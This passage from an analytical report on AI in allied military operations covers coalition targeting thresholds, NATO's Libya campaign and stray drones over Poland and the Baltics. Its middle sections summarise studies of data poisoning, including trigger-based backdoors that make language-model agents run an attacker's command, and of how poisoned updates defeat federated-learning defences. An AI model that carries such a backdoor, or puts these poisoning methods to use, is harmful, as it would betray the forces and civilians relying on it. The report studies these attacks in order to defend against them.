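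American policy places responsibility with the operator and the chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the June memorandum places it there rather than with external regulators. This is reasonably clear for one country's forces, but this strike involves three chains of command, and commanders in each can blame the others.

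CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including both the drone and the software that merges sensor data and selects targets. This would help bring B's software under the rules for weapons, which might otherwise not apply because the software carries no explosive. In a coalition, however, the weapon system would have three owners, who would still need to agree before the operation which of them investigates a mistake and compensates the victims.

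### How NATO assigned tasks over Libya

Coalitions fought under different national rules long before AI, usually by giving each country only the tasks it would accept. In NATO's 2011 air campaign over Libya, for example, eight of the alliance's 28 members bombed ground targets: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States. Dutch fighters patrolled the no-fly zone but did not bomb. Sweden, then outside NATO, sent reconnaissance jets but barred them from attacking ground targets.

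Planners put these limits into the daily flying schedule, which they normally begin preparing about three days ahead. Each country that flew strikes also had a representative at the operations centre who could refuse a target on its behalf, a power known as a red card. If one country refused, the commander could offer the target to another. This arrangement placed most of the danger and expense on a few members, but it let governments with very different rules take part in one campaign.

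The method controlled aircraft better than information. At first, Sweden allowed even its reconnaissance flights only to support the no-fly zone, but it widened their task in June. Germany opposed the intervention and withdrew its crew members from NATO's jointly operated radar planes in the Mediterranean because they might help direct another country's strike. A had the same problem with its surveillance drone. A country that objects strongly enough can keep its sensors out of the operation, or run a separate mission, as the EU did in the Red Sea, but the coalition then has less information.

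### When machine speed defeats the commander

The Libya campaign supports the opposing view, that a competent commander can assign tasks around national differences. Oktenli replies that this view relies on the slow process that autonomous systems replace, because they are built to act faster than a commander can decide. NATO's targeting doctrine is a series of deliberate phases with decision points for the commander, and a drone may not leave enough time for them.

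This reply overlooks decisions that can be made before the attack. Staff could decide the day before that A's video will never reach C's armed drones, or will reach them only for targets that A has already approved. The drones could then operate at full speed within those limits. Speed alone is not the problem if people know in advance which systems will work together and on what.

They often will not know. Networks that choose the best-placed weapon at the moment of attack, like the one in the American exercise that Lin-Greenberg described, assemble a new chain for each target. If ten sensors, three targeting programs and twenty armed drones can combine freely, there are 600 possible chains, too many for anyone to review by hand. The legal character of a situation can also change partway through. For example, when a parked launcher prepares to fire, C's rule switches from approved area to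 self-defence.

The time available matters as much as the number of chains. If reaching a red-card holder takes ten minutes, the old method works for a launcher that will stay parked for an hour but fails for one that will fire in four minutes. Planned strikes on bridges and depots will mostly allow enough time, however fast the software is, but air defence mostly will not.

An officer may also have enough time to approve an attack but not to judge it. NOTUS reports that the AI model Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 American attacks on Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, or one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because different people would have handled many of the attacks in parallel and some of the planning may have been done earlier. But American forces also hit a girls' school that they had labelled a military site, reportedly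 because of outdated data. At a Washington hearing that September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A country that insists on human approval may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

### Oktenli's four remedies

Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before joining a shared system. The declaration might list the kinds of target, the area, the hours and the approval needed for each. B's software would then check the rules of A, B and C before proposing an attack. This would apply the method used in Libya at machine speed, with the red card written into the software.

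The technology seems feasible, since many weapons already have more than one setting. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a single loitering munition may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that its AI carries out. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can complete a whole mission on their own, but their operators reportedly make the final decision to attack.

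Writing the declaration would be harder. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" cannot go into a database until somebody decides what it means for a specific launcher at a specific place and time. Governments may resist this because vague wording leaves them more freedom to act. They also have a military reason to keep thresholds secret, since an enemy who learned that A's drones never attack without approval would know it could stop them by jamming their radio links. If the Pentagon reviews its directive every year, the American entry will need regular checking.

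The shared system would also log which threshold it applied when it acted. The Senate committee's draft would require American systems to record target-selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. A coalition log would have to add whose rule the system used, and allies would need access to it. They could use the log to settle disputes after a bad strike, though not to prevent one. One such dispute was over whether anyone ordered the launch that destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003.

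Oktenli's remaining proposals are to rehearse threshold disagreements in exercises and to make the strictest declared threshold the default. Rehearsals are the cheapest of the four remedies and need no new software. Officers could time how long it takes to reach each ally's representative, so that commanders would know which attacks are too fast for a telephone call. The Senate committee also wants a US command for robotics and autonomous systems that would cover training and interoperability. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a Pentagon memo has set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If that command's work comes to include allied exercises, it would be well placed to run the rehearsals.

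### The strictest rule in a fast attack

Using the strictest threshold would have protected A in the example, because C's drone would have waited for an officer's approval. But thresholds cannot always be ranked by strictness. One ally may allow attacks anywhere with approval, while another allows them without approval but only inside a defined area. To satisfy both, the system could attack only inside that area and with approval, which is stricter than either country's own rule.

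The restrictions add up as more allies join. If each of five allies would permit 90 per cent of proposed attacks, and their objections are unrelated, all five would permit only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). With ten allies the figure is 35 per cent. The loss would be smaller in practice because real objections overlap, and smaller still if the default counted only the countries whose systems take part in a strike.

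Refusing to attack a parked truck may do little harm, but delays matter more in defence. Suppose 40 attack drones approach a base at 180 kilometres an hour and the radar detects them 15 kilometres away. The defenders have five minutes. If one officer needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only 20, and the other 20 drones get through. Against missiles flying at 900 kilometres an hour, the same officer has one minute and can approve four shots. More officers would help, as would approving the whole wave in one decision, but the declared threshold would have to allow that.

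In 2003, Patriot units first fired on an ally in self-defence and then needed an approval that was too slow for ballistic missiles. A workable default would therefore need an exception for defence, and Directive 3000.09 contains a possible model. The 2023 text exempts some operator-supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. A coalition could adopt the strictest threshold for attacks it chooses to make and a common, more permissive one for incoming missiles and drones, with a person able to stop the firing. Allies would still have to agree on what counts as an incoming missile, since Patriot's criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado jet coming in to land.

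## Corrupting shared data through one ally

Lin-Greenberg argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that some alliance members protect their networks and data less carefully than others, that rivals will look for the easiest way in, and that flawed data from one member can then affect operations across the alliance. AI is central to this argument because systems that learn from data can also learn from flawed data.

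Lin-Greenberg describes a rival who corrupts stored images so that recognition software misses military targets, labels them as civilian, or labels civilian buildings as military. Staff would at best have to clean the data or analyse images by hand again, and at worst forces would attack civilians. The supporting evidence is a laboratory study in which researchers made software classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

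### How data poisoning works

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks on training data by their aim. Some make a model worse at everything. Others make it fail on particular objects, such as one type of missile launcher, while it works normally on the rest. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. Backdoors are the hardest to find, because tests show nothing wrong unless they include the trigger.

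In earlier experiments on language models, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. If that were true, pooling data would protect an alliance, because the other members' clean data would dilute one member's bad data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that diluting bad documents with clean text gives much less protection than earlier work assumed. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other bodies, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 bad documents through the training text to make each model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it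 worked at every model size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent, the share in earlier work, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

However, gibberish is a simple fault that is easy to notice, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must choose their documents before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. The study also did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. In a side experiment, the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text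 slowly weakened this behaviour.

### What the 2026 studies added

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing, would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of three sizes on text that included 0.1 per cent poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. The agent with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. Standard tests of ability showed no sign of the backdoor.

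A second kind of trigger worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts with the largest agent. In a single run with that trigger, cutting the bad documents from about 500,000 to 2,500 reduced its success rate from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Planting a harmful action therefore seems to take far more bad data than planting gibberish, at least in models this small.

Clean training can also remove a backdoor. In one set-up in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a later stage that taught models to prefer better answers switched off the planted behaviour. The same kind of training had almost no effect on the backdoors that Hu, Hu and colleagues planted. This may be because they added their bad data at the very start of training, while the other study added it during a later and much smaller round.

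Developers filter the text they collect, so a planted document may never reach a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much malicious text survives collection and cleaning, and concluded that public discussion pages are a feasible route into training data. This complicates Lin-Greenberg's argument, because an attacker who uses public pages doesn't need to break into any ally's systems. If several countries build on the same public data or the same commercial model, one backdoor could reach all of them, however well each guards its own network.

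### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

Target classifiers mostly learn from images, and there is much less evidence about corrupting image data. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (*AutoDetect*, 2025) tested an attack on software that recognises military vehicles. They assembled 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small visual pattern to some of the training pictures and relabelled the vehicles in them as trucks, so that the software would learn to identify a vehicle as a truck whenever the pattern appeared.

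The attack worked poorly. When 20 per cent of the training pictures were corrupted, it succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, it succeeded at most 52 per cent of the time, but the model's score on clean pictures fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100, which a developer would probably notice. The model mislabelled clean pictures about as often as pictures containing the pattern, so the false labels may have caused most of the errors.

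One ally could easily supply even 40 per cent of this collection, which is fewer than 600 pictures. In a large collection, a much smaller share might be enough if the number of bad examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for text. The TNO experiment did not test this, because it did not vary the size of the collection. Liezenga and colleagues warn that subtler attacks, which already work on simpler image classifiers, might be adapted to military ones.

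They built a detector that learns to reconstruct ordinary pictures and flags any part it reconstructs badly. Given one clean and one poisoned picture from the military collection, it would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time. On another collection, it did no better than chance when the pattern was very small. The detector also has to examine the pictures themselves, and allies may refuse to share them.

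### Training a common model without pooling data

Federated learning lets partners train a common model without handing over their raw data. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes the steps. A server sends the current model to each partner, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new model and repeats the cycle.

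Federated training suits allies who want to learn from each other's battlefield experience without revealing what their sensors can do. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, warn that one compromised nation's updates could spread errors through the shared model, hiding warnings and distorting its account of the enemy. A partner could also use the model without contributing to it, or query it repeatedly to extract other members' secrets. The paper describes these attacks but does not test them.

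Federated learning makes poisoning harder to investigate because it keeps each ally's images private, so the other allies cannot check them. Secure multiparty computation, which Lin-Greenberg proposes as a remedy for reluctance to share, has a similar drawback. It lets software calculate with inputs that stay hidden, including any false ones.

### One false update among five

Suppose five allies are training a common classifier. One of its parameters is the weight it gives to a hot engine as evidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank. Four allies' updates would raise that weight by 2, 3, 3 and 4. The server that combines the updates can take the mean of all five, take the median (the middle value in order), or exclude the update furthest from the rest and average the others.

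| Fifth ally's update | Mean | Median | Mean without the furthest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 or 3.25 (2 and 4 are equally far from the rest) |
| 13 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 503 | 103 | 3 | 3 |

Taking the mean lets one attacker move the common model as far as it likes, but the median does not move at all in this example. *FedRAD* (2021) gives a similar example with ten partners, where the median stays at 3 even when four of them send false values. However, attackers who control a majority of the partners can still determine the median.

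Now suppose that the fifth ally is honest and sends 13 because it fights in snow, where a hot engine stands out much more. A careful attacker might have sent the server the same number. The mean of 5 is too high for four allies and too low for the fifth. The median is the same as if the fifth ally had sent 3, so its soldiers get a classifier that doesn't account for the snow on their front.

Excluding the furthest update has the same effect on the model, and it also treats an honest ally as an attacker. According to the survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), defences that exclude partners whose updates are far from the rest basically assume that everyone's data are alike. In *FedRAD*'s experiments, two defences blocked some honest partners when the data differed greatly, even with no attacker. An alliance using such a rule would risk losing the data it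 most needs, which come from the member whose conditions are unlike everyone else's.

The server could instead test each update on a trusted set of clean examples, a method that *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes. If the set included good pictures of vehicles in snow, the test might show that the fifth ally is right, but without them its honest update would look harmful. The allies would therefore have to give the server some of the images that federated learning was supposed to let them keep to themselves, and agree on who runs the server.

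### When honest allies disagree among themselves

The median also becomes easier to attack when honest allies differ. Suppose two allies fight in the desert and send 1 and 2, while two fight in snow and send 8 and 9. The mean of these four values is 5. A fifth ally can make the median 2 by sending −100 or 8 by sending 100, so it can decide which pair gets a suitable model. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) showed that simple attacks of this general kind defeat the median and two other common defences.

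No way of combining the updates removes the problem completely. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a lower limit on the error that a malicious minority can cause. If *n* partners take part and *f* of them are malicious, the worst-case squared error is at least

**f ÷ (n − 2f) × the variance of the honest updates**

The variance measures how far the honest updates spread around their mean. With one attacker among five partners, the error is at least a third of that variance. With two, the minimum error rises sixfold, to twice the variance. This minimum is zero if the honest updates are identical, so an alliance is safest from poisoning when its members' updates are most alike, which is also when they have the least to learn from each other.

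Some methods first blend each update with similar ones to make honest partners look more alike. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives the condition under which one such method helps. The condition can hold only if fewer than one partner in nine is malicious, so it fails with one attacker among five partners. Blending may not be needed when partners' data differ moderately. In tests for *Giskard* (2026), a version of the median stayed competitive with other defences in such cases, even against attackers who could see every honest update, but severe differences could defeat it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much allies' military data differ.

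### Separate models or a common one

Suppose each of NATO's 32 members has a 2 per cent chance of having its training data corrupted in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one member's data is corrupted is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 per cent. If each member trains its own model, the expected number of countries with a corrupted model is 0.64. If all of them share one model, and corrupted data from any one member can spoil it, the expected number is about 15, which is the case for keeping systems separate.

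The comparison reverses if the server builds the common model from the median of the members' contributions and the members' data are similar. An attacker would then have to corrupt about half of the members, which is almost impossible if each has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupted, and even a member with corrupted data would receive a sound model. The danger in sharing therefore depends heavily on how the server combines contributions. Raising the weakest member's security would help under either arrangement, since a real attacker would target that member.

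Separate models also make corruption easier to notice, provided that allies compare their results. If one country's classifier labels a vehicle a truck and four others label it a tank, the allies have a reason to investigate. If they all shared the corrupted model, they would all see "truck" and have no disagreement to alert them. But countries that develop models separately often have no routine for comparing results, and a warning may not reach the allies who need it, as happened with Patriot's false missile tracks in Jordan before the invasion of Iraq.

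In a shared system, one team can inspect everything and send a correction to every member, but a mistake reaches them just as fast. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about networks of AI agents, where shared information lets agents coordinate but also gives attackers a way in.

Allies could keep separate models but share test pictures, results and warnings about suspect data. They could then still detect an attack when their models disagree. Comparing results would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test pictures, and small countries would have to use classifiers trained on less data.

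### Forged orders and fake intelligence

An adversary can also deceive an ally's staff directly. Lin-Greenberg expects rivals to use AI to imitate a commander's voice or face and issue false orders, or to produce fake satellite images and intelligence reports. Coalitions may be easier to fool because their officers often haven't worked together, so they may not notice an odd phrase or an unlikely order from someone imitating a foreign general. Lin-Greenberg cites a civilian case from 2019, in which criminals cloned an energy executive's voice and got an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

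Calling the commander back on a known line, or asking for a code agreed in advance, would work however good a voice imitation was, unless the adversary also controlled the line or had the code. These checks take time, but learning to recognise voices would be a poor defence because imitations keep improving. To help allies act quickly, Lin-Greenberg suggests giving junior commanders more authority in advance, but concedes that this also gives rivals more opportunities to deceive them.

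An enemy would usually gain more from forging an order to withdraw or hold fire than from forging one to attack its own troops, so the most likely harm is a lost position or a confused defence. A third party that wanted a war might forge an order to attack, which would lead to escalation much more directly than a poisoned classifier would. Fake recordings of leaders could also do damage, even if no troops moved. Lin-Greenberg imagines one in which a leader questions the alliance during a crisis, and other governments have to use scarce time to find out whether their ally still intends to fight.

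None of these works documents a poisoning attack on an allied military system, or a forged order that allied troops obeyed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe the threats they study as "not yet widely observed in practice". The works are mostly experiments and forecasts rather than surveys of real incidents, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A government that found corrupted data in a targeting system would have reason to keep it secret, and a well-made backdoor might go unnoticed until somebody used it.

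## Stray weapons over NATO territory, 2022 to 2026

Russia and Ukraine routinely interfere with the navigation of each other's weapons, though there is no public case of an adversary poisoning an allied AI system. Some weapons from their war have come down in NATO countries. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and in 2026 a series of drones entered Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Each time, governments had to decide whether Russia had attacked them, and mistaking an accident for an attack could have led to a much larger war.

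### The missile at Przewodów

The missile struck Przewodów, about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border, on 15 November 2022, during one of Russia's heaviest bombardments of Ukraine. The first reports blamed Russia, but officials had a better explanation in less than a day. Times in the table are in Polish local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November, about 15:40 | A missile hits a grain facility and kills two men. |
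| That evening | The Associated Press quotes a senior US intelligence official as saying that Russian missiles crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, calls it a Russian attack on collective security. The Pentagon says it cannot corroborate the report. |
| Around midnight | Poland's foreign ministry says the missile was Russian-made and summons the Russian ambassador. President Andrzej Duda says there is no conclusive evidence of who fired it. |
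| Early on 16 November | Western leaders attending a summit in Bali hold an emergency meeting. President Joe Biden says the missile's trajectory makes it unlikely that it came from Russia. |
| Around midday | Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, say it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile and that nothing suggests a deliberate attack. |

Some of the confusion came from the words "Russian-made". The fragments came from a missile for the S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defence system that both Russia and Ukraine used, so the missile's design did not show who had fired it. Russia had also been firing S-300 missiles at ground targets, so the type of missile did not prove that it had been fired to shoot something down.

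The missile's flight path was better evidence. A NATO military official told CNN that a NATO surveillance aircraft over Poland had tracked it. In September 2023 the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that experts working for Polish prosecutors had concluded that the missile was Ukrainian, and that Russian launchers had been too far away to reach the village with that type of missile. The most likely explanation is that a Ukrainian crew fired at an incoming Russian missile and missed, and their missile then failed to destroy itself. Zelensky at first said he had no doubt that the missile was not Ukrainian, but later said that nobody knew for certain. AI played no known part in the incident. The S-300 uses older automation, and the mistaken claims that Russia had fired the missile came from people.

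Several things slowed the response. Polish and American officials had tracking data to check, and they declined to endorse the Associated Press report, which the agency corrected the next day. No second missile followed, so Poland lost little by waiting. Many of the leaders who would have had to agree on a response were in the same place. Poland raised the readiness of some military units, a step it could easily reverse. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, tried to telephone his Russian counterpart but could not get through, so contact with Moscow did not help.

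NATO's founding treaty also left time to investigate. Under Article 4, members consult whenever one of them believes its territory, independence or security is under threat, but the article requires only a discussion. Poland considered invoking it that night and decided against it once the evidence pointed to Ukraine, though NATO ambassadors still met the next day.

Under Article 5, NATO members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. The article sets no deadline, and the allies would first have to agree that an armed attack had taken place. They have invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The stray Ukrainian interceptor that hit the Polish village was not an attack on Poland, so Article 5 did not apply. If Russia had hit the village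 by accident, the allies would have had to decide whether an unintended strike counts as an armed attack, which the treaty does not settle.

### How jamming and spoofing divert a drone

Long-range drones usually navigate by satellite. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. WTOP's *Europe faces a Ukrainian drone problem as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* explains that jamming prevents the receiver from calculating a position, while spoofing makes it calculate the wrong one.

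A jammed drone may keep flying by estimating its position from its speed, its heading and the time since its last reliable fix, but the errors in this estimate grow as it flies. If the autopilot cannot detect a crosswind of 20 kilometres an hour, the wind will push the drone 30 kilometres off course after an hour and a half, in a direction the jammers do not control.

Spoofing can push a drone in a chosen direction. Suppose a Ukrainian drone is flying north through Russia, 20 kilometres east of the Latvian border, and false signals place it 30 kilometres east of where it is. The autopilot steers 30 kilometres west to return to its route, which takes the drone 10 kilometres into Latvia. The spoofers would also need to know its planned route and keep up the deception until it arrived if they wanted to guide it to a particular building. But they may only want to protect a port and not care where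 the drone ends up.

No public account of the Baltic incidents mentions AI guidance. Governments have published little about the drones, so it can't be ruled out, but a simple autopilot that used a false position would explain the diversions. Some newer drones navigate by comparing camera images of the ground with a stored map, and radio interference cannot falsify either one. In this case, more AI on board might have kept drones out of the Baltic states.

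### The drones of 2026

Ukraine spent much of 2026 attacking Russia's Baltic Sea ports with drones. The ports handle nearly 40 per cent of Russia's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026), and the drones' routes passed close to the Baltic states and Finland. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine incidents in the Baltic states in all of 2025 and at least 15 between January and 21 May 2026. Some of the earlier drones were Russian, including one that crashed in Latvia in September 2024.

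In late March several drones flew over or exploded in the Baltic states. One crashed in Latvia, where the armed forces identified it from its debris (Latvian National Armed Forces, *A drone that crashed in Latvia has been identified*, 2026). Lithuania's radars did not detect another, according to *Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW.

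On 7 May three drones entered Latvia from Russia. One hit an oil depot in the town of Rēzekne and damaged four empty tanks, another crashed elsewhere and the third flew out again. NATO fighters patrolled the border for several hours. Their orders allowed them to fire only after identifying a target by eye and only if certain that no civilians were at risk, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). In mid-May a drone carrying explosives crashed in Lithuania's Utena district without any radar detecting it.

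The first shootdown came on 19 May, when a Romanian fighter based in Lithuania destroyed a drone over Estonia. NATO told Reuters that this was the first time its Baltic air patrols had fired a missile in the alliance's defence since they began in 2004.

The next day a drone heading towards Vilnius caused Lithuania's first red air alert, and members of parliament took shelter underground. Russia and Belarus were holding joint nuclear drills at the time, the Kyiv Independent reported in *Lithuania sounds air alarm for first time due to suspected drone threat*. Bad weather kept the Romanian fighters on the ground, so Portuguese F-16s flew down from Estonia. The drone had entered Latvia from Russia, crossed into Belarus, returned to Latvia and then entered Lithuania, where it disappeared from radar. Searchers found no wreckage, and Lithuania's chief of defence said, "There's no object, so there's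 nothing to talk about," according to *Drones in the sky, lessons on the ground* (2026) by LRT, the country's public broadcaster.

On 8 June a French Rafale shot down a drone near the Latvian village of Berzgale, about 30 kilometres from the Russian border. Latvia's defence minister told reporters that NATO command made the final decision to fire (Sytas and Laizans (2026), *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*). On 14 August an Italian Eurofighter shot down another drone over Latvia's Balvi district while two Turkish F-16s were in the air under NATO command (Connor (2026), *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*). That alert lasted 50 minutes.

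NATO jets failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania on the night of 10 to 11 November. Radar operators were following three drones over Belarus when, at about 1:20 a.m., they detected a fourth that crossed into Lithuania. It briefly entered Poland, turned back and flew north across Lithuania into Latvia, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). Pilots saw it near Kaunas but did not fire, because debris could have fallen on people below. They later tried twice to shoot it down. One missile missed and destroyed itself, and its remains fell in the Biržai district, Rear Admiral Giedrius Premeneckas said in BNS's *Kariuomenė* (2026). Officials in Latvia tracked the drone for a while and then lost it.

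On 27 November, Latvia used a new option, launching an interceptor drone, and also called on NATO fighters. The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the military did not say what happened to the intruder (Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

| Date | Incident | Who launched the drone | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Crash in Latvia | Ukraine | Latvian forces, from the debris |
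| 7 May | Oil depot hit in Latvia | Ukraine | WTOP, later that month; Latvia had not confirmed it the next day |
| Mid-May | Undetected crash in Lithuania | Ukraine | Lithuania's defence minister, after nearly a week |
| 19 May | Shot down over Estonia | Ukraine | Estonian officials, the same day |
| 20 May | Lost over Lithuania | Unknown | No wreckage to identify |
| 8 June | Shot down over Latvia | Not announced | Latvian forces blamed Russian interference but named no launcher |
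| 14 August | Shot down over Latvia | Ukraine | Latvian forces, six days later |
| 11 November | Missed over Lithuania | Unknown | Lithuania's military thought a diverted Ukrainian drone possible |
| 27 November | Brief entry into Latvia | Unknown | Latvian forces did not identify it |

### Russian responsibility and Russian intent

Russia certainly jams and spoofs signals around the Baltic, but it is harder to prove that it diverted a given drone. On 8 June Latvia detected Russian electronic warfare before the drone crossed the border, which is fairly good evidence that Russia diverted it. On the day of the 14 August intrusion, Latvian National Armed Forces' *Foreign drone shot down by allied fighter jets in Latvian airspace* (2026) attributed it to Russian interference, although the armed forces did not yet know whose drone it was. Six days later, after examining the wreckage, they were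 less certain about Russia's part. Latvian National Armed Forces' *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) identified the drone as Ukrainian and said it had "most likely" been under Russian influence.

Officials also use the word "responsible" loosely. After the oil depot incident, Latvia's defence ministry held Russia responsible while conceding that nobody had confirmed where the drones came from. It reasoned that Russia had started the war and that Russian jamming can change a drone's course. OSW observes that Baltic governments deliberately stress Russia's guilt rather than Ukraine's. Blaming Russia is a reasonable moral judgement about the war, but it does not explain why a particular drone changed course.

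The evidence that Russia meant to send drones into NATO territory is weaker still. Ukraine's foreign ministry spokesperson, Heorhii Tykhyi, told Reuters that Ukraine had intelligence showing that Russia was doing this deliberately, and Lithuania's foreign minister said the same in May. Neither published any proof. Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, had declined to comment on the claim in April (LRT's *Lithuania declines comment on claim Russia diverted Ukrainian drones to Baltics* (2026)), and an adviser to the president said only that it was possible. In late May a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that Ukraine was still investigating how Russia was causing the diversions.

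Ukraine also has a reason to blame Russia for the stray drones, because otherwise the blame could fall on its own choice of routes. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flies its drones close to the Baltic border, knowing that Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this.

Flight records could help show whether Russia deliberately steered the drones towards NATO or only disrupted their navigation. Drones with disrupted navigation should have strayed in many directions, depending on the wind and on how each autopilot reacted. If Russia was steering them, more of them should have turned west than chance would explain. The count of Baltic incidents is not enough to test this, because it leaves out every drone that strayed and crashed in Russia or Belarus. Ukraine has the best records of where its drones were when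 it lost contact with them, but it has not published those records.

Attribution became harder in August. Lithuania's defence minister said military intelligence had information that Russia was considering attacks on infrastructure in the Baltic region and would probably use Ukrainian-made drones. According to Lrytas' *Žiniasklaida* (2026), Russia could then deny having attacked NATO. If that is right, debris from a Ukrainian drone no longer proves that Ukraine launched it, just as a Soviet-designed missile in Przewodów did not prove that Russia had fired it. The warning was also open to distortion, as when Mamaev (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Vesti, reported it under a headline about a possible strike on the Baltics by Ukrainian drones and mentioned Russia's suspected role only further down.

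The Baltic cases support the claim that an adversary can divert a friendly side's weapons, but nobody has shown publicly that Russia did so in order to harm the alliance.

### What Ukraine and its neighbours share

Ukraine is not a NATO member, but it depends on the Baltic states' support, and its drones fly past their borders. It does not appear to tell them the routes in advance. Andris Sprūds, then Latvia's defence minister, called routes operational information and said Ukraine had to decide whether to share them (Khomenko (2026), in *Ukraine Offers Battle-Tested Drone Experts to NATO’s Baltic Frontier After Airspace Breaches*). A leak would help Russia shoot the drones down. Latvia also withheld information, refusing to name the model of the drone its allies shot down in August so as not to harm Ukraine's plans.

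Advance notice of routes would also be of limited use. A spoofed drone has left its route, so the plan would not show where it was going, although it would make it easier to guess whose it was. At the end of March, Lithuania's deputy defence minister made a more modest request, that Ukraine report any drone it knew had gone missing near the border (European Pravda's *Lithuania wants Ukraine to warn Baltic states about stray drones near borders* (2026)). Such a report would reveal very little to Russia, which may have caused the loss. However, jamming can also cut the drone's link to its operators, so Ukraine might not know that it had strayed until it crashed.

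Identification friend or foe (IFF) is unlikely to help, because an attack drone that answered radio queries over Russia could reveal its position. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, wanted Ukraine to fit remote self-destruct devices, but these would work only if the operator could still reach the drone or the drone could detect its own error.

Ukraine and Latvia exchange information after incidents. An agreement between them, published by the Latvian Cabinet of Ministers, also provides for exchanging tactical, operational and intelligence information, subject to each side's secrecy rules. That wording is broad enough to cover lost drones. One of the clearest advance warnings, however, came from Belarus, Russia's ally, which told Lithuania and Latvia about approaching drones on 20 May (LRT (2026)). Belarus warned Lithuania again on the night of 10 November (Pozirk's *Belarus warned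 Lithuania of approaching drones, Lithuanian defense minister says* (2026)).

NATO's connections worked better than the claim about separate national systems suggests. LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia* (2026) reports that Pevkur said after the May shootdown that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania share airspace surveillance. This let a Romanian pilot based in Lithuania defend Estonia. French and Italian pilots later did the same over Latvia. None of the public accounts describes allied aircraft firing at each other or two allies disagreeing about whether to shoot.

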